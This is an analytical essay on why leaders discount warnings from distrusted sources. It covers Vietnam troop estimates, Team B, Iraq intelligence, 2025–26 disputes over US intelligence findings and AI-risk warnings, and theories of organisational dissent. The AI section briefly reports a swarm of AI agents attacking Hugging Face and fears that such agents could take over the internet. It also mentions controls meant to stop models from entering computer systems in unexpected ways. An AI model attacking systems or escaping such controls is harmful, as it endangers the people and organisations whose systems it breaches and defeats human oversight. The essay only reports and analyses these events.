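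Officers in Saigon tended to regard CIA analysts as desk-bound outsiders, but the command reacted in much the same way to one of its own. In May 1967 its intelligence chief, General Joseph McChristian, drafted a cable with much higher figures for the irregular forces. He later testified that Westmoreland had called it a political bombshell and kept it. Westmoreland disputed this account of his motives and said he had questioned the figures on their merits. If McChristian's testimony is accurate, the main obstacle was the unwelcome conclusion, since he was not a rival. In this respect the dispute also differs from the earlier dissent of George Ball, a senior State Department official who opposed the policy of escalation itself.

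Helms decided as he did because he wanted an agreed estimate and did not think the dispute worth a breach with the military. He had the authority to insist on the CIA's figure and no reason to think less of his own analysts than of the army's. Rovner warns that analysts who accept a conclusion under pressure can become committed to it, which makes it harder for them to learn from later evidence. Adams refused to accept the conclusion and spent years trying to get the count corrected, both inside the CIA and after he left.

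### Team B and Soviet forces, 1976

Distrust of the CIA was mostly private in the Vietnam dispute, but in the mid-1970s critics of its work on the Soviet Union stated their distrust openly and persuaded the government to act on it. A group of former officials, scientists and academics thought the annual estimate of Soviet nuclear forces, produced by the CIA and other agencies, consistently understated the threat. Many of them also opposed détente, the policy of reducing tension with the Soviet Union through arms agreements.

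The critics were right that the estimates had repeatedly erred during the 1960s, predicting that the Soviet Union would deploy fewer intercontinental missiles than it did. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, published a detailed account of these failures in 1974. The critics also accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", meaning they assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. In the critics' view, analysts paid too much attention to counting weapons and too little to what Soviet military writers said the weapons were for.

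A board of outside advisers to the president proposed that a separate group examine the same evidence. The CIA's director, William Colby, refused in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed the following year. Three panels of outsiders, together known as Team B, studied Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic aims. The panel on strategic aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became the most controversial. It concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

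Some of the panel's reasoning made its conclusion almost impossible to refute. The panel found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a new kind of system for detecting submarines without using sound, yet it didn't lower its estimate and suggested that American intelligence might have missed one already deployed. But failing to find a system could make its existence more likely only if finding one would make it less likely, which is absurd.

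The panel's numbers were also unreliable. It thought the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. The panel on accuracy had helped to raise American intelligence's estimate of the accuracy of the SS-19, one of the main Soviet missiles, and in 1985 American intelligence substantially lowered that estimate. Pipes continued to defend the report and argued that it had been right about Soviet military doctrine. That claim is harder to check than a bomber count, because the Soviet Union never fought the war its doctrine described.

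The CIA's own estimates were also too high. An internal CIA review in 1989 found that nearly all the forecasts made from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. The agency had already concluded in 1983 that Soviet military spending had grown by only about 2 per cent a year since 1976. The critics were therefore right to call the estimates unreliable, but they mistook the direction of the error. Because the agencies had guessed low in the 1960s, the critics expected them to keep doing so, but the analysts may already have overcorrected.

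Distrust of the source is a better explanation here than in 1941 or 1967, because the critics objected to the agencies' methods, described a pattern in their record and asked for a different group to interpret the same evidence. But dislike of the conclusion also affected what they asked for. In 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee criticised the choice of members for the panel on Soviet aims, who represented only one part of expert opinion. If the critics had doubted only the agencies' competence, they could have chosen a more mixed group instead of people who already shared their suspicion of the Soviet Union.

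In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy devoted to defence, and the agency's hardline critics eagerly cited the new figure. Their reaction doesn't show whether they accepted only welcome evidence or sincerely distrusted an agency they thought complacent, since either would have led them to cite it. But they misused the figure, because the CIA had found mainly that Soviet weapons cost more to make than it had thought, not that there were more of them.

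Rovner treats the affair as politicisation by the Ford administration and attributes it more to domestic politics than to organisations or personalities. Ronald Reagan was challenging President Ford for the Republican nomination and attacking détente. Even an administration that trusted the CIA completely might therefore have agreed to Team B to satisfy people who distrusted the agency.

### Iraq, 2002

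In October 2002 an American national estimate concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March, and inspectors who searched the country afterwards found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Three disputes about sources preceded the war, and distrust played a different role in each.

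**The aluminium tubes.** Iraq had tried to buy up to 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA and most other agencies thought they were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories employed the government's leading centrifuge specialists, disagreed. Its experts thought the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick for an efficient centrifuge, and noted that Iraq had used tubes of the same alloy and size for artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed about the tubes. It also rejected the claim that Iraq had clearly restarted its nuclear programme, which the Department of Energy accepted on other grounds.

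The CIA replied that the tubes met more exacting specifications than rockets required, and army specialists in conventional weapons supported the agency. In its 2004 report, the Senate Intelligence Committee found this argument wrong and concluded that the available information had indicated the tubes were for rockets. Postwar inspectors also concluded that they were for rockets.

The estimate recorded both dissents, as Kent's successors had intended when they built the process. But few members of Congress read the full text. The public version, released a few days after the classified one, said only that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, without revealing that these specialists included the government's own centrifuge experts. Members of the public who gave the dissent little weight were not discounting a faction they distrusted, because they did not know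 who had dissented.

Secretary of State Colin Powell did know about the dissents. His own intelligence bureau had written the strongest one, and it sent him objections to drafts of his February 2003 speech to the United Nations. He removed some doubtful claims but kept the one about the tubes, while acknowledging that experts disagreed. The dissenters worked for him, so he was not dismissing a rival camp. Distrust fits his choice less well than deference to the majority and to the CIA, combined with the pressure to make a case for an administration that had already committed itself in public.

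**The Pentagon's separate analysis.** Officials under Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's head of policy, distrusted the CIA. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Feith's office set up a small group to re-examine raw intelligence reports for links between terrorist organisations and states. Accounts often attribute the group's work to the Office of Special Plans, which belonged to the same part of the Pentagon but mainly planned policy on Iraq.

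The group believed that the CIA had missed a close relationship between Iraq and al-Qaeda. It thought the analysts had wrongly assumed that a secular government and religious extremists would not cooperate, and had demanded a courtroom standard of proof. In July 2002 one of its members advised senior officials to read a CIA report for its content and ignore the agency's interpretation. That advice is an unusually explicit case of discounting because it separates the facts in the report from the agency's judgment.

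The criticism of the CIA's assumption was reasonable in principle, since enemies of the same country sometimes cooperate. But the group's own standards were much looser. It treated an alleged meeting in Prague between an Iraqi intelligence officer and one of the hijackers as established, although the CIA could not confirm it. The 9/11 Commission later found no evidence that Iraq and al-Qaeda had worked together on attacks against the United States.

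The group also gave the CIA little chance to answer. It briefed the agency's director, George Tenet, in August 2002. In September it gave senior White House staff a version of the same briefing, with an added slide on supposed faults in how the agencies assessed the evidence. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2007 that the work was lawful and authorised but inappropriate, because the office had presented alternative intelligence assessments without making clear enough that they differed from the agencies' own. Feith replied that his staff had only questioned intelligence, as policy officials should.

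Feith's staff accepted weak evidence of a link between Iraq and al-Qaeda but demanded strong evidence for doubts about it. Distrust of the CIA is part of the explanation, but it does not account for this difference in standards, since a reader who thinks the CIA reasons badly should be just as strict with a report from Prague. Motivated reasoning fits the difference better.

Iraqi exiles supplied some of the most alarming claims about Iraq's weapons. The Iraqi National Congress, an opposition group led by Ahmed Chalabi, introduced American officials and journalists to people who said they had seen secret weapons programmes. The CIA had fallen out with Chalabi in the 1990s, and many officials there and in the State Department considered his organisation unreliable. Pentagon officials thought the CIA was ignoring valuable witnesses because it disliked Chalabi.

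The sceptics were right. The Iraqi National Congress wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein, so it had reason to offer witnesses to weapons whether or not the weapons existed. In 2006 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the group had tried to influence American policy by providing false information through defectors. Besides the group's motive, the sceptics had an official warning from the Defense Intelligence Agency, issued in May 2002, that one of the group's defectors, who claimed to know about mobile biological laboratories, was making up his story. His claim still appeared in the October estimate and Powell's speech because the people who prepared them missed or did not know about the warning.

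A reader who distrusted only Chalabi's organisation would still have accepted the most damaging witness, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball. He had told German intelligence that he had worked on mobile biological laboratories. In 2005, a presidential commission on the intelligence failures found no proof that Chalabi's group had directed him. American officers had not been able to question him, and satellite pictures showed a wall where he had described vehicles driving in and out. Some CIA officers doubted him before the war, and in 2011 he admitted that he had lied. Whichever camp he belonged to, his reports deserved suspicion because nobody had checked them properly.

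### Comparing the disputes

| Dispute | Distrusted source | Best reason for distrust | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| German attack, 1941 | Britain and Soviet agents | Britain wanted Stalin in the war, and Germany planted false reports | Firm belief that Hitler would wait |
| Enemy strength, 1967 | CIA analysts | They extrapolated from few documents | Unwelcome conclusion |
| Soviet forces, 1976 | The CIA and other agencies | They had underestimated missile numbers in the 1960s | Distrust, mixed with opposition to détente |
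| Iraq: the tubes | Energy and State Department experts | Little | Deference to the majority, and a public text that hid who dissented |
| Iraq: links to al-Qaeda | The CIA | It may have ruled out cooperation too quickly | Distrust, with a lower standard for welcome reports |
| Iraq: exile claims | Chalabi's organisation | It wanted an invasion, and one of its witnesses had invented his story | Justified distrust, which some readers did not share |

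Distrust of a faction was the main reason for discounting an assessment in fewer of these disputes than is commonly assumed. Stalin and Westmoreland each rejected the disputed conclusion even when it came from their own side, and Powell set aside the doubts of his own bureau. Distrust had the most influence on Team B's supporters, Feith's staff and the officials who doubted Chalabi. Of these three groups, only the officials who doubted Chalabi turned out to be right.

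Doubts about Chalabi and doubts about the CIA both began with the suspicion that the source wanted a certain policy, but the doubters differed in what else they knew. Chalabi's critics could point to a witness who had invented his story, just as Carver could point to a ceiling on the military's count. Both facts showed that a report would have come out the same whatever the truth was. Team B's supporters had only the CIA's past errors, which no longer reflected the work of the analysts they were judging. Stalin had good evidence of German deception, but he used it to dismiss accurate and inaccurate reports alike.

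Distrust of one camp can also lead people to trust its opponents too much. Pentagon officials who thought the CIA was biased were more receptive to Chalabi's witnesses partly because the CIA disliked them. In Weatherall and O'Connor's simulation, doctors similarly rely on whoever shares their other beliefs. But those doctors report real results, unlike some of Chalabi's witnesses.

These disputes are famous because a war, an invasion or a public scandal followed, so they are a poor guide to how often distrust misleads decision-makers. If leaders dismiss 100 warnings from sources they distrust, and 95 are false alarms, historians will write about the five disasters, and their readers will conclude that such warnings are usually right. In a less famous case, according to the published summary of Holloway's work, Stalin was also wary of his intelligence services' findings about the American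 atomic bomb, and was right to be.

Cases in which a leader believed a distrusted source and prevented an attack are missing too, because they may leave historians nothing to notice, and critics may even call the warning a false alarm. To find out how often distrust leads to mistakes, researchers would need to collect warnings before anyone knew which were correct, record how much each reader trusted the source, and follow all the warnings, including the ones that came to nothing.

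## The second Trump administration, intelligence findings and AI warnings

In two disputes from 2025 and 2026, American leaders dismissed warnings and gave their reasons before anyone knew whether most of the warnings would prove correct. President Donald Trump and his senior officials regarded both the intelligence agencies and the people warning about AI as political opponents. Because the decision-makers were largely the same but the experts and subjects differed, comparing the disputes helps show whether the leaders objected to the sources or to the conclusions.

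### Findings on Venezuela and Iran

In January 2025 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council, which produces the national estimates, whether Venezuela's government had directed the criminal gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026), the official who passed on the request and a critic of the administration, recalls that the question closely matched the wording of the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which lets a president deport citizens of a hostile country. The administration used the law to deport Venezuelan migrants, so the council's answer mattered in court.

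The council concluded that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had not directed the gang to come, although FBI analysts thought some Venezuelan officials had helped its members migrate. Curlee reports that the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the finding. The acting chair refused, and in May Gabbard fired him and another senior analyst. She also moved the council from the CIA to her own office. Betts (2025) reports in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* that her spokesperson said this would end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence.

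If Gabbard's staff thought the council was hopelessly biased, they would have learned nothing about Venezuela from a revised answer, but it could still have persuaded judges who trusted the council. The pressure to revise therefore fits Rovner's oversell model better than it fits simple distrust.

Gabbard herself presented an analysis that contradicted Trump's claim that Iran had decided to build a nuclear weapon. Trump responded, "I don't care what she said." He had chosen her for her job, so he probably did not dismiss the analysis out of hostility to her, though he may have thought she was only repeating what the agencies had told her.

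After American forces bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the press reported a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that the attack had done less damage than Trump claimed. The agency called its assessment preliminary and gave it "low confidence", a label analysts use when evidence is fragmentary or doubtful. Officials therefore had good reason to give it little weight until they knew more. But the administration rejected the assessment and later fired the agency's director. Curlee attributes the firing to damage assessments that contradicted the president. If she is right, the administration went beyond discounting an uncertain estimate and gave the next director a reason to report whatever damage the president claimed.

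Curlee also writes that during the later war with Iran, the White House seemed surprised by Iran's willingness to close the Strait of Hormuz. She cites no assessment that predicted this, so the surprise does not prove that officials ignored a warning.

### The case for distrusting the agencies

The administration says it is restoring objectivity to agencies that worked against Trump. Much of its case concerns a January 2017 assessment that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election to help him. John Ratcliffe, Trump's CIA director, ordered a review of it in 2025. The reviewers found that the authors had worked to a tight deadline and that excessive secrecy had kept information from colleagues. The assessment also included the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump that his opponents had paid for, even though senior analysts objected.

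The administration could also point to an October 2020 letter in which 51 former intelligence officers wrote that emails from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son looked like part of a Russian operation. Federal prosecutors later used the laptop as evidence in court.

These faults justified some extra caution about the agencies' judgments of Trump. But the Senate Intelligence Committee examined the 2017 assessment and supported it. The committee had a Republican majority, which included Marco Rubio, later Trump's Secretary of State. Its support is more persuasive because the Republicans had little to gain politically from endorsing a finding that embarrassed a president of their own party.

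The dispute over the dossier is also a weak reason to distrust the analysts Gabbard dismissed. Senior analysts had objected to a doubtful source, and their superiors overruled them. This suggests that the agencies needed more protection from pressure from the top, but Gabbard dismissed an analyst for resisting such pressure.

In July 2026 the administration accepted much weaker evidence for a claim it liked. Trump said in a televised address that China had interfered in the 2020 election, although the agencies had jointly concluded that it "did not intend to try to affect the election". To support him, the White House released raw intelligence reports and a three-page CIA note asserting that the Chinese Communist Party had decided in 2018 to defeat him. According to Curlee, the note had no date, no named office and no description of its sources.

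A reader who distrusts the agencies' analysts may sensibly go back to the raw reports, but then needs to know more about where those reports came from. The administration had criticised the Russia assessment for using a doubtful source, yet it used an unsourced note about China, which suggests that its standards for sources depended on the conclusion.

Betts thinks that abuses by Trump's side far outweigh any lapses by intelligence staff. He also fears that, for a long time to come, whichever party is out of power will assume the agencies' claim to be impartial is false. The dismissals make that assumption more reasonable, because analysts who expect to lose their jobs for contradicting the president are likely to support him whether he is right or wrong. Democrats would then have reason to discount any assessment that agreed with him.

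A later Democratic president might try to restore the agencies' independence by replacing their leaders, but Betts expects many people would see this as revenge. Republicans would then have their own reason to think that analysts serve whoever is in power.

### AI danger as a "hoax"

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of advanced AI. He cited AI's growing ability to build its own successors and a July attack on the company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Amodei worried that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that development needed pacing, and Elon Musk also called for more government oversight.

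Trump responded two days later. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes posts in which he called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and said only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI. He suggested that the people who wanted guardrails had also warned about climate change. According to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026), Trump grouped the AI warnings with the Russia investigation and his impeachments.

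Climate change is real, so warning about it does not count against anyone's judgment the way a record of false alarms would. Even a mistake about the climate would show little about whether an executive understands his own company's AI models. Participants in the experiment by Marks and colleagues made a similar error when they used people's politics to judge their skill at sorting shapes.

Trump's reactions suggest that he disliked the conclusion more than he distrusted one faction. His administration had quarrelled with Anthropic for months, but he also dismissed a warning from Altman, whom he had met only the week before. On the day of his posts, he telephoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a public interview, and they agreed that people were too alarmed. Trump showed no suspicion of Huang's motives, although a slowdown would cost Nvidia money because AI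 companies are among its main customers.

Trump also had economic reasons to find the warnings unwelcome. AI investment had produced a large share of economic growth in his second term, and share prices slipped that morning at the prospect of a slower build-out. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because a meeting with Altman does not prove that Trump trusted him.

### Sacks's argument about regulatory capture

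David Sacks, a technology investor, was Trump's AI "czar" until the spring of 2026 and remained an influential adviser. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported. *Regulatory capture* means that companies bend rules to serve themselves at the public's expense. Sacks's remarks over the following year support a more complete argument:

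1. If the government has to test and approve every advanced model, companies will face high costs and long delays.
2. The largest companies can afford this, but start-ups cannot. If a review cost $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of it, while a start-up that had raised $40 million would lose half its money.
3. Public fear makes such rules more likely, so the largest companies benefit from fear whether or not the danger is real.
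4. These companies could slow down without anyone's permission, but they keep building, which suggests that they do not believe their own warnings.
5. Their warnings are therefore weak evidence of danger.

Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that Sacks called the proposed system a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for licences. The executives' record also gives him some support. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 both Altman and Amodei had withdrawn earlier warnings about mass job losses. Honest forecasters also change their minds, but anyone who remembered the original warnings had reason to treat the next ones more cautiously.

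In May 2025 Sacks said that loss of control and widespread job losses were "legitimate things to worry about", but that people were exaggerating them without evidence. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes him as "open to evidence" and as describing Anthropic's Mythos model as "at the level of a cyber weapon". He mainly disputes how severe and imminent the dangers are, so his position is easier to defend than Trump's.

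Whether regulation would crush start-ups depends on how legislators write it. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, which Anthropic supported, puts its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the start-up in the example would be exempt from them. A system of government approval for every model might have no such exemption, so Sacks's objection is stronger against that proposal. But Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called his charge "a convenient line" for people who already want faster development.

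Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports his offer to support any that does. He told CBS News, "If you can't control it, then don't do it" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). The usual reply is that less careful rivals will overtake a company that stops. Sacks uses the same reasoning about countries when he says that China would "race ahead" if America paused. If competition can lead a worried country to keep building, it can do the same to a worried company. Amodei's decision to keep building is therefore weak evidence that he is insincere.

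Sacks also suspects an organised campaign, and has described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". The September alarm began when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a public warning. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks thought the resignation was "orchestrated".

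amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter that takes Sacks's side, sets out the evidence. The Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before Coxon posted his announcement, and three professional advocates shared the announcement within 15 minutes. A fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had recommended $516,000 for one advocate's organisation in 2025 and more than $2 million for another's. But the newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing any of the posts. Coxon denied working with outside groups, according to Bolt (2026), in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*.

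Even proof of careful planning would be weak evidence about the danger itself, because people who sincerely fear a disaster and people who exaggerate one both try to reach a large audience. Shared funding matters more for judging how many of the warnings are independent, although a donor may have chosen groups that already agreed. Open Philanthropy, which critics had named as the largest funder of such groups, told Fortune (2025) that it supports nonpartisan work and that leaders across the political spectrum share its concern about AI.

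The newsletter's better point is that Coxon produced no hidden document. When WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet." His warning was mainly a forecast, so readers had to rely more on his judgment than they would have with a leaked test result.

### Whose interests the warnings served

The people who warned about AI in 2025 and 2026 had different interests, so distrusting "the companies" as a group treats strong and weak evidence alike. Amodei's earlier predictions of mass job losses suited Anthropic in one way, because employers who believe AI can replace office workers have a reason to buy it. It is harder to tell whether his call for slower development served the company. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* notes that a slowdown could save the company billions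 of dollars in training costs but help rivals catch up.

Evan Hubinger's warning went more clearly against his employer's interest. He leads alignment science at Anthropic, researching how to make AI systems do what people intend. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he called Coxon's warning correct and said the company had no plan yet. Even if safety researchers become more important when people fear AI, Hubinger could have stressed the danger without embarrassing his company shortly before its share sale.

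| Warning | Effect on the company's interest | Whether outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will eliminate many office jobs | Mostly helpful, because it advertises the product | Yes, from employment figures over several years |
| A swarm of AI agents could soon take over the internet | Mixed | Only in part, by testing what agents can do now |
| Anthropic has no plan yet (Hubinger) | Harmful | Partly, by asking to see its plans |
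| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Harmful to OpenAI | Yes, because the victim had its own records |
| Mythos could be used for serious cyberattacks | Mixed, because it advertises the model's power but invites restrictions | Yes, by testing the model |

A reader who distrusts every AI company can therefore still accept that the July attack happened and that Mythos is dangerous in the wrong hands. These facts make Amodei's fear of a larger attack more plausible, but they do not show that his timetable is right. Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to check, so the reader's trust in the forecaster matters most there.

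Checking also requires a tester the sceptic trusts. Sacks doubts that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is independent of AI companies, so he should welcome tests by someone else. He should also expect questions about his own interests, since he invests in technology. According to Fortune (2025), his firm moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when he began advising the White House, which removed part of his conflict of interest.

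### Why executives would ask for ruinous regulation

Trump voiced suspicion by asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Vice President J. D. Vance shared that suspicion. In remarks published by Business Standard, he said it felt "a little bit weird" that so many AI companies were begging for regulation, and he compared their request to a Trojan horse.

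If AI executives ask for rules that would ruin their companies, their request is a statement against interest and deserves extra belief. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI is as dangerous as the executives claim. If the rules would help the companies, he might expect the executives to ask for them 60 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 40 per cent when it is not, so a request would raise his estimate only to 14 per cent. If the rules would hurt the companies, he might expect a request 30 per cent of the time when the danger is real and only 3 per cent when it is not, so a request would raise his estimate to 53 per cent.

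Trump and Sacks give conflicting reasons for dismissing the executives. Trump says the rules could destroy the executives' companies, while Sacks says the rules would protect those companies from competition. Both claims could be true only if the executives are asking for strict rules in public while expecting mild ones in practice.

The executives may also have expected Trump to refuse, which would have let them look responsible while giving up almost nothing. But talking about danger was risky for Anthropic, because the government had already restricted its models in June. The request deserves more weight than Sacks gives it, but less than it would if the executives had accepted a large and certain loss.

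Some of Sacks's objections would stand even if he trusted the executives. In November 2026 he predicted that Democrats would use a federal AI department to censor opinions, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Someone could believe every warning about AI and still think that such a department, or falling behind China, would be worse than the risk from AI.

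### What the administration did about the risks

The administration had acted on one AI danger three months before Trump's posts. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department cited national security and cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. In September, Trump boasted that his administration had stopped the company "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. Sacks, who defended the order, had himself compared an Anthropic model to a cyber weapon, which suggests that the order was not just part of Trump's quarrel with the company.

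Trump's later actions also conflicted with the claim that the danger was a hoax. On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls and audits. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vance spoke that day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But the White House was also considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

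CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines set when administration officials met the companies on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. The controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, which is close to what OpenAI's agents did in the July attack.

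Trump's language changed less. An executive order told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but imposed no duties on companies. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) reports that on 8 October he posted that the White House considered people "THE ENEMY" if they used the old term. He also created a task force to keep America ahead in the technology, and in November he said he was "100 percent in favor" of super intelligence, according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026).

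Officials may have come to take the risks more seriously, or they may have wanted to reassure voters and avoid stricter laws. The December meeting took place a month after Democrats won control of Congress, so the election cannot explain it, though the prospect of new laws can. Even before the election, leading Republican senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. The accord is also weaker evidence of what officials believe than the June order, because the accord is voluntary and the order took two models away from their users.

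At the December meeting, officials repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This is a specific claim about the evidence, which independent cryptographers can test. The officials did not call the discoveries a hoax or question the companies' motives.

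## Dissent inside organisations: speaking up, falling silent, leaving

Specialists who expect distrustful managers to ignore their assessments may soften them, stop writing them or find another job. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members who think an organisation is getting worse can leave it (*exit*) or stay and try to change it (*voice*). *Loyalty* is an attachment that makes people put off leaving, and so gives them more reason to speak up.

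Hirschman began with a puzzle about Nigeria's railway, which kept performing badly even though it competed with lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost the people most likely to complain. Public money covered its losses, so their departure didn't force it to improve.

A safety team can lose its strongest critics in the same way. Suppose three of its ten members put the chance that a product is dangerous at 60 per cent and the other seven put it at 20 per cent, giving an average of 32 per cent. If those three resign, the average falls to 20 per cent, and a manager who sees only the average may think the product has become safer.

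Leaving can also make a warning stronger. Hirschman argued that managers listen more carefully to people who might leave, and a resignation is more credible than a complaint because the person resigning gives something up. Jacob Coxon combined what Hirschman called exit and voice when he published his warning as he left Anthropic. But someone who has resigned can no longer threaten to leave, and no longer attends the meetings where managers make the next decision.

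Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham (2022) tested part of Hirschman's theory in *Expectations, Wage Hikes and Worker Voice*. Just after a disappointing pay rise at an Indian garment company, they invited randomly chosen workers to give anonymous opinions of their jobs and supervisors. These workers were less likely to quit than those not invited, and the difference was greatest among the most disappointed. An organisation may therefore be able to keep unhappy members by asking for their views, even if it does little in response.

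### Why people stop raising concerns

In *Organizational Silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) tried to explain why most members of an organisation may know about a problem but not tell their superiors. They traced this silence partly to managers' fear of criticism and partly to three beliefs that managers seldom state: that employees are selfish and untrustworthy, that management knows best, and that disagreement is unhealthy. Managers who hold these beliefs keep decisions to themselves, create few ways for staff to report problems and react badly to those who do. Employees compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is pointless or dangerous.

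The theory implies that distrust can hide the harm it does. A manager who thinks her staff raise concerns only to protect their jobs will hear fewer concerns, and may take the quiet as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Morrison and Milliken offered a theory but no measurements. In a later study with Patricia Hewlin (2003), they interviewed 40 employees, and 85 per cent recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a superior. The sample was small, and one such occasion in a career does not mean that an employee is generally silent.

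The NHS Staff Survey, an annual questionnaire for health workers in England, has a much larger sample. More than 700,000 people completed it in 2024, about half of those who received it. About 62 per cent said they felt safe speaking up about anything that concerned them, but only about half were confident that their organisation would address the concern. At least one respondent in nine therefore felt safe speaking up without being confident that it would help. These answers measure expectations, not how often managers acted on a concern, and the staff who did not reply may have been more or less confident than those who did.

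Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, found that managers were less likely to support ideas from employees who challenged existing practice than from those who suggested ways to support it. Managers also rated the challengers as worse performers. Burris linked this partly to how loyal or threatening managers thought the employees were, which suggests that someone can become a distrusted source by disagreeing.

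### When agreement pays

Subordinates may repeat a manager's opinion even if she never punishes anyone for disagreeing. Canice Prendergast (1993) showed why in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*. In the model, a firm wants an employee to investigate a question but cannot check whether his answer is right, so it judges his work by comparing his report with the manager's own impression. This rewards careful work, because two people who look for the truth will tend to agree. But it also rewards the employee for guessing what the manager thinks.

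Suppose half of a company's products have a serious fault. An analyst's test is right 80 per cent of the time, and his manager's hunch is right 60 per cent. She pays him a $1,000 bonus if his report matches her hunch. The table shows his average bonus when his test finds a fault.

| What he knows about her hunch | If he reports the fault | If he reports no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $560 | $440 |
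| A rumour, right 70% of the time, that she thinks there is no fault | $353 | $647 |
| She has told him that she thinks there is no fault | $0 | $1,000 |

If a subordinate knows nothing about his manager's opinion, his own finding is the best guide to it, so he earns more by telling the truth. Even a rumour about her opinion is enough to make lying more profitable, though he trusts his test more than her hunch.

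The manager may then think the analyst has confirmed her belief that there was no fault, when he has only repeated it back to her. If she thinks he reported his test result, she will be 86 per cent sure that the product is sound. If she knew that the test had found a fault, she would put the chance of a fault at 73 per cent.

Abolishing the bonus would remove the analyst's reason to lie, but also his reason to work. Suppose he would want at least $50 for the effort of a careful test. If he doesn't know the manager's hunch, testing raises his average bonus from $500 to $560, so it is worth doing. With a fixed salary, he gains nothing by testing. Prendergast concluded that firms may choose weak incentives and accept less effort in return for more honest reports. In this example, the manager could also withhold her hunch until the analyst has reported.

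### George Ball and the tolerated dissenter

A dissenter can have a regular chance to speak and still change nothing. Thomson (1968), in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, described how this worked in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, where he had been an East Asia specialist from 1961 to 1966. He called it the "domestication of dissenters".

His main example was George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department. In 1961 Ball warned President Kennedy that proposals to send troops would put 300,000 Americans in Vietnam within five years. According to American Diplomacy's *Going to War in Vietnam* (2007), Kennedy replied that Ball was "just crazier than Hell" and that it wouldn't happen. By the end of 1966 about 385,000 Americans were there.

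As the Vietnam War grew under President Johnson, Ball's colleagues encouraged him to act as the administration's devil's advocate and periodically asked him to argue against the war. Thomson thought this satisfied everyone, because Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right and the others could feel that they had listened. Johnson treated another doubter, Bill Moyers, with similar affection and reportedly greeted him at meetings as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

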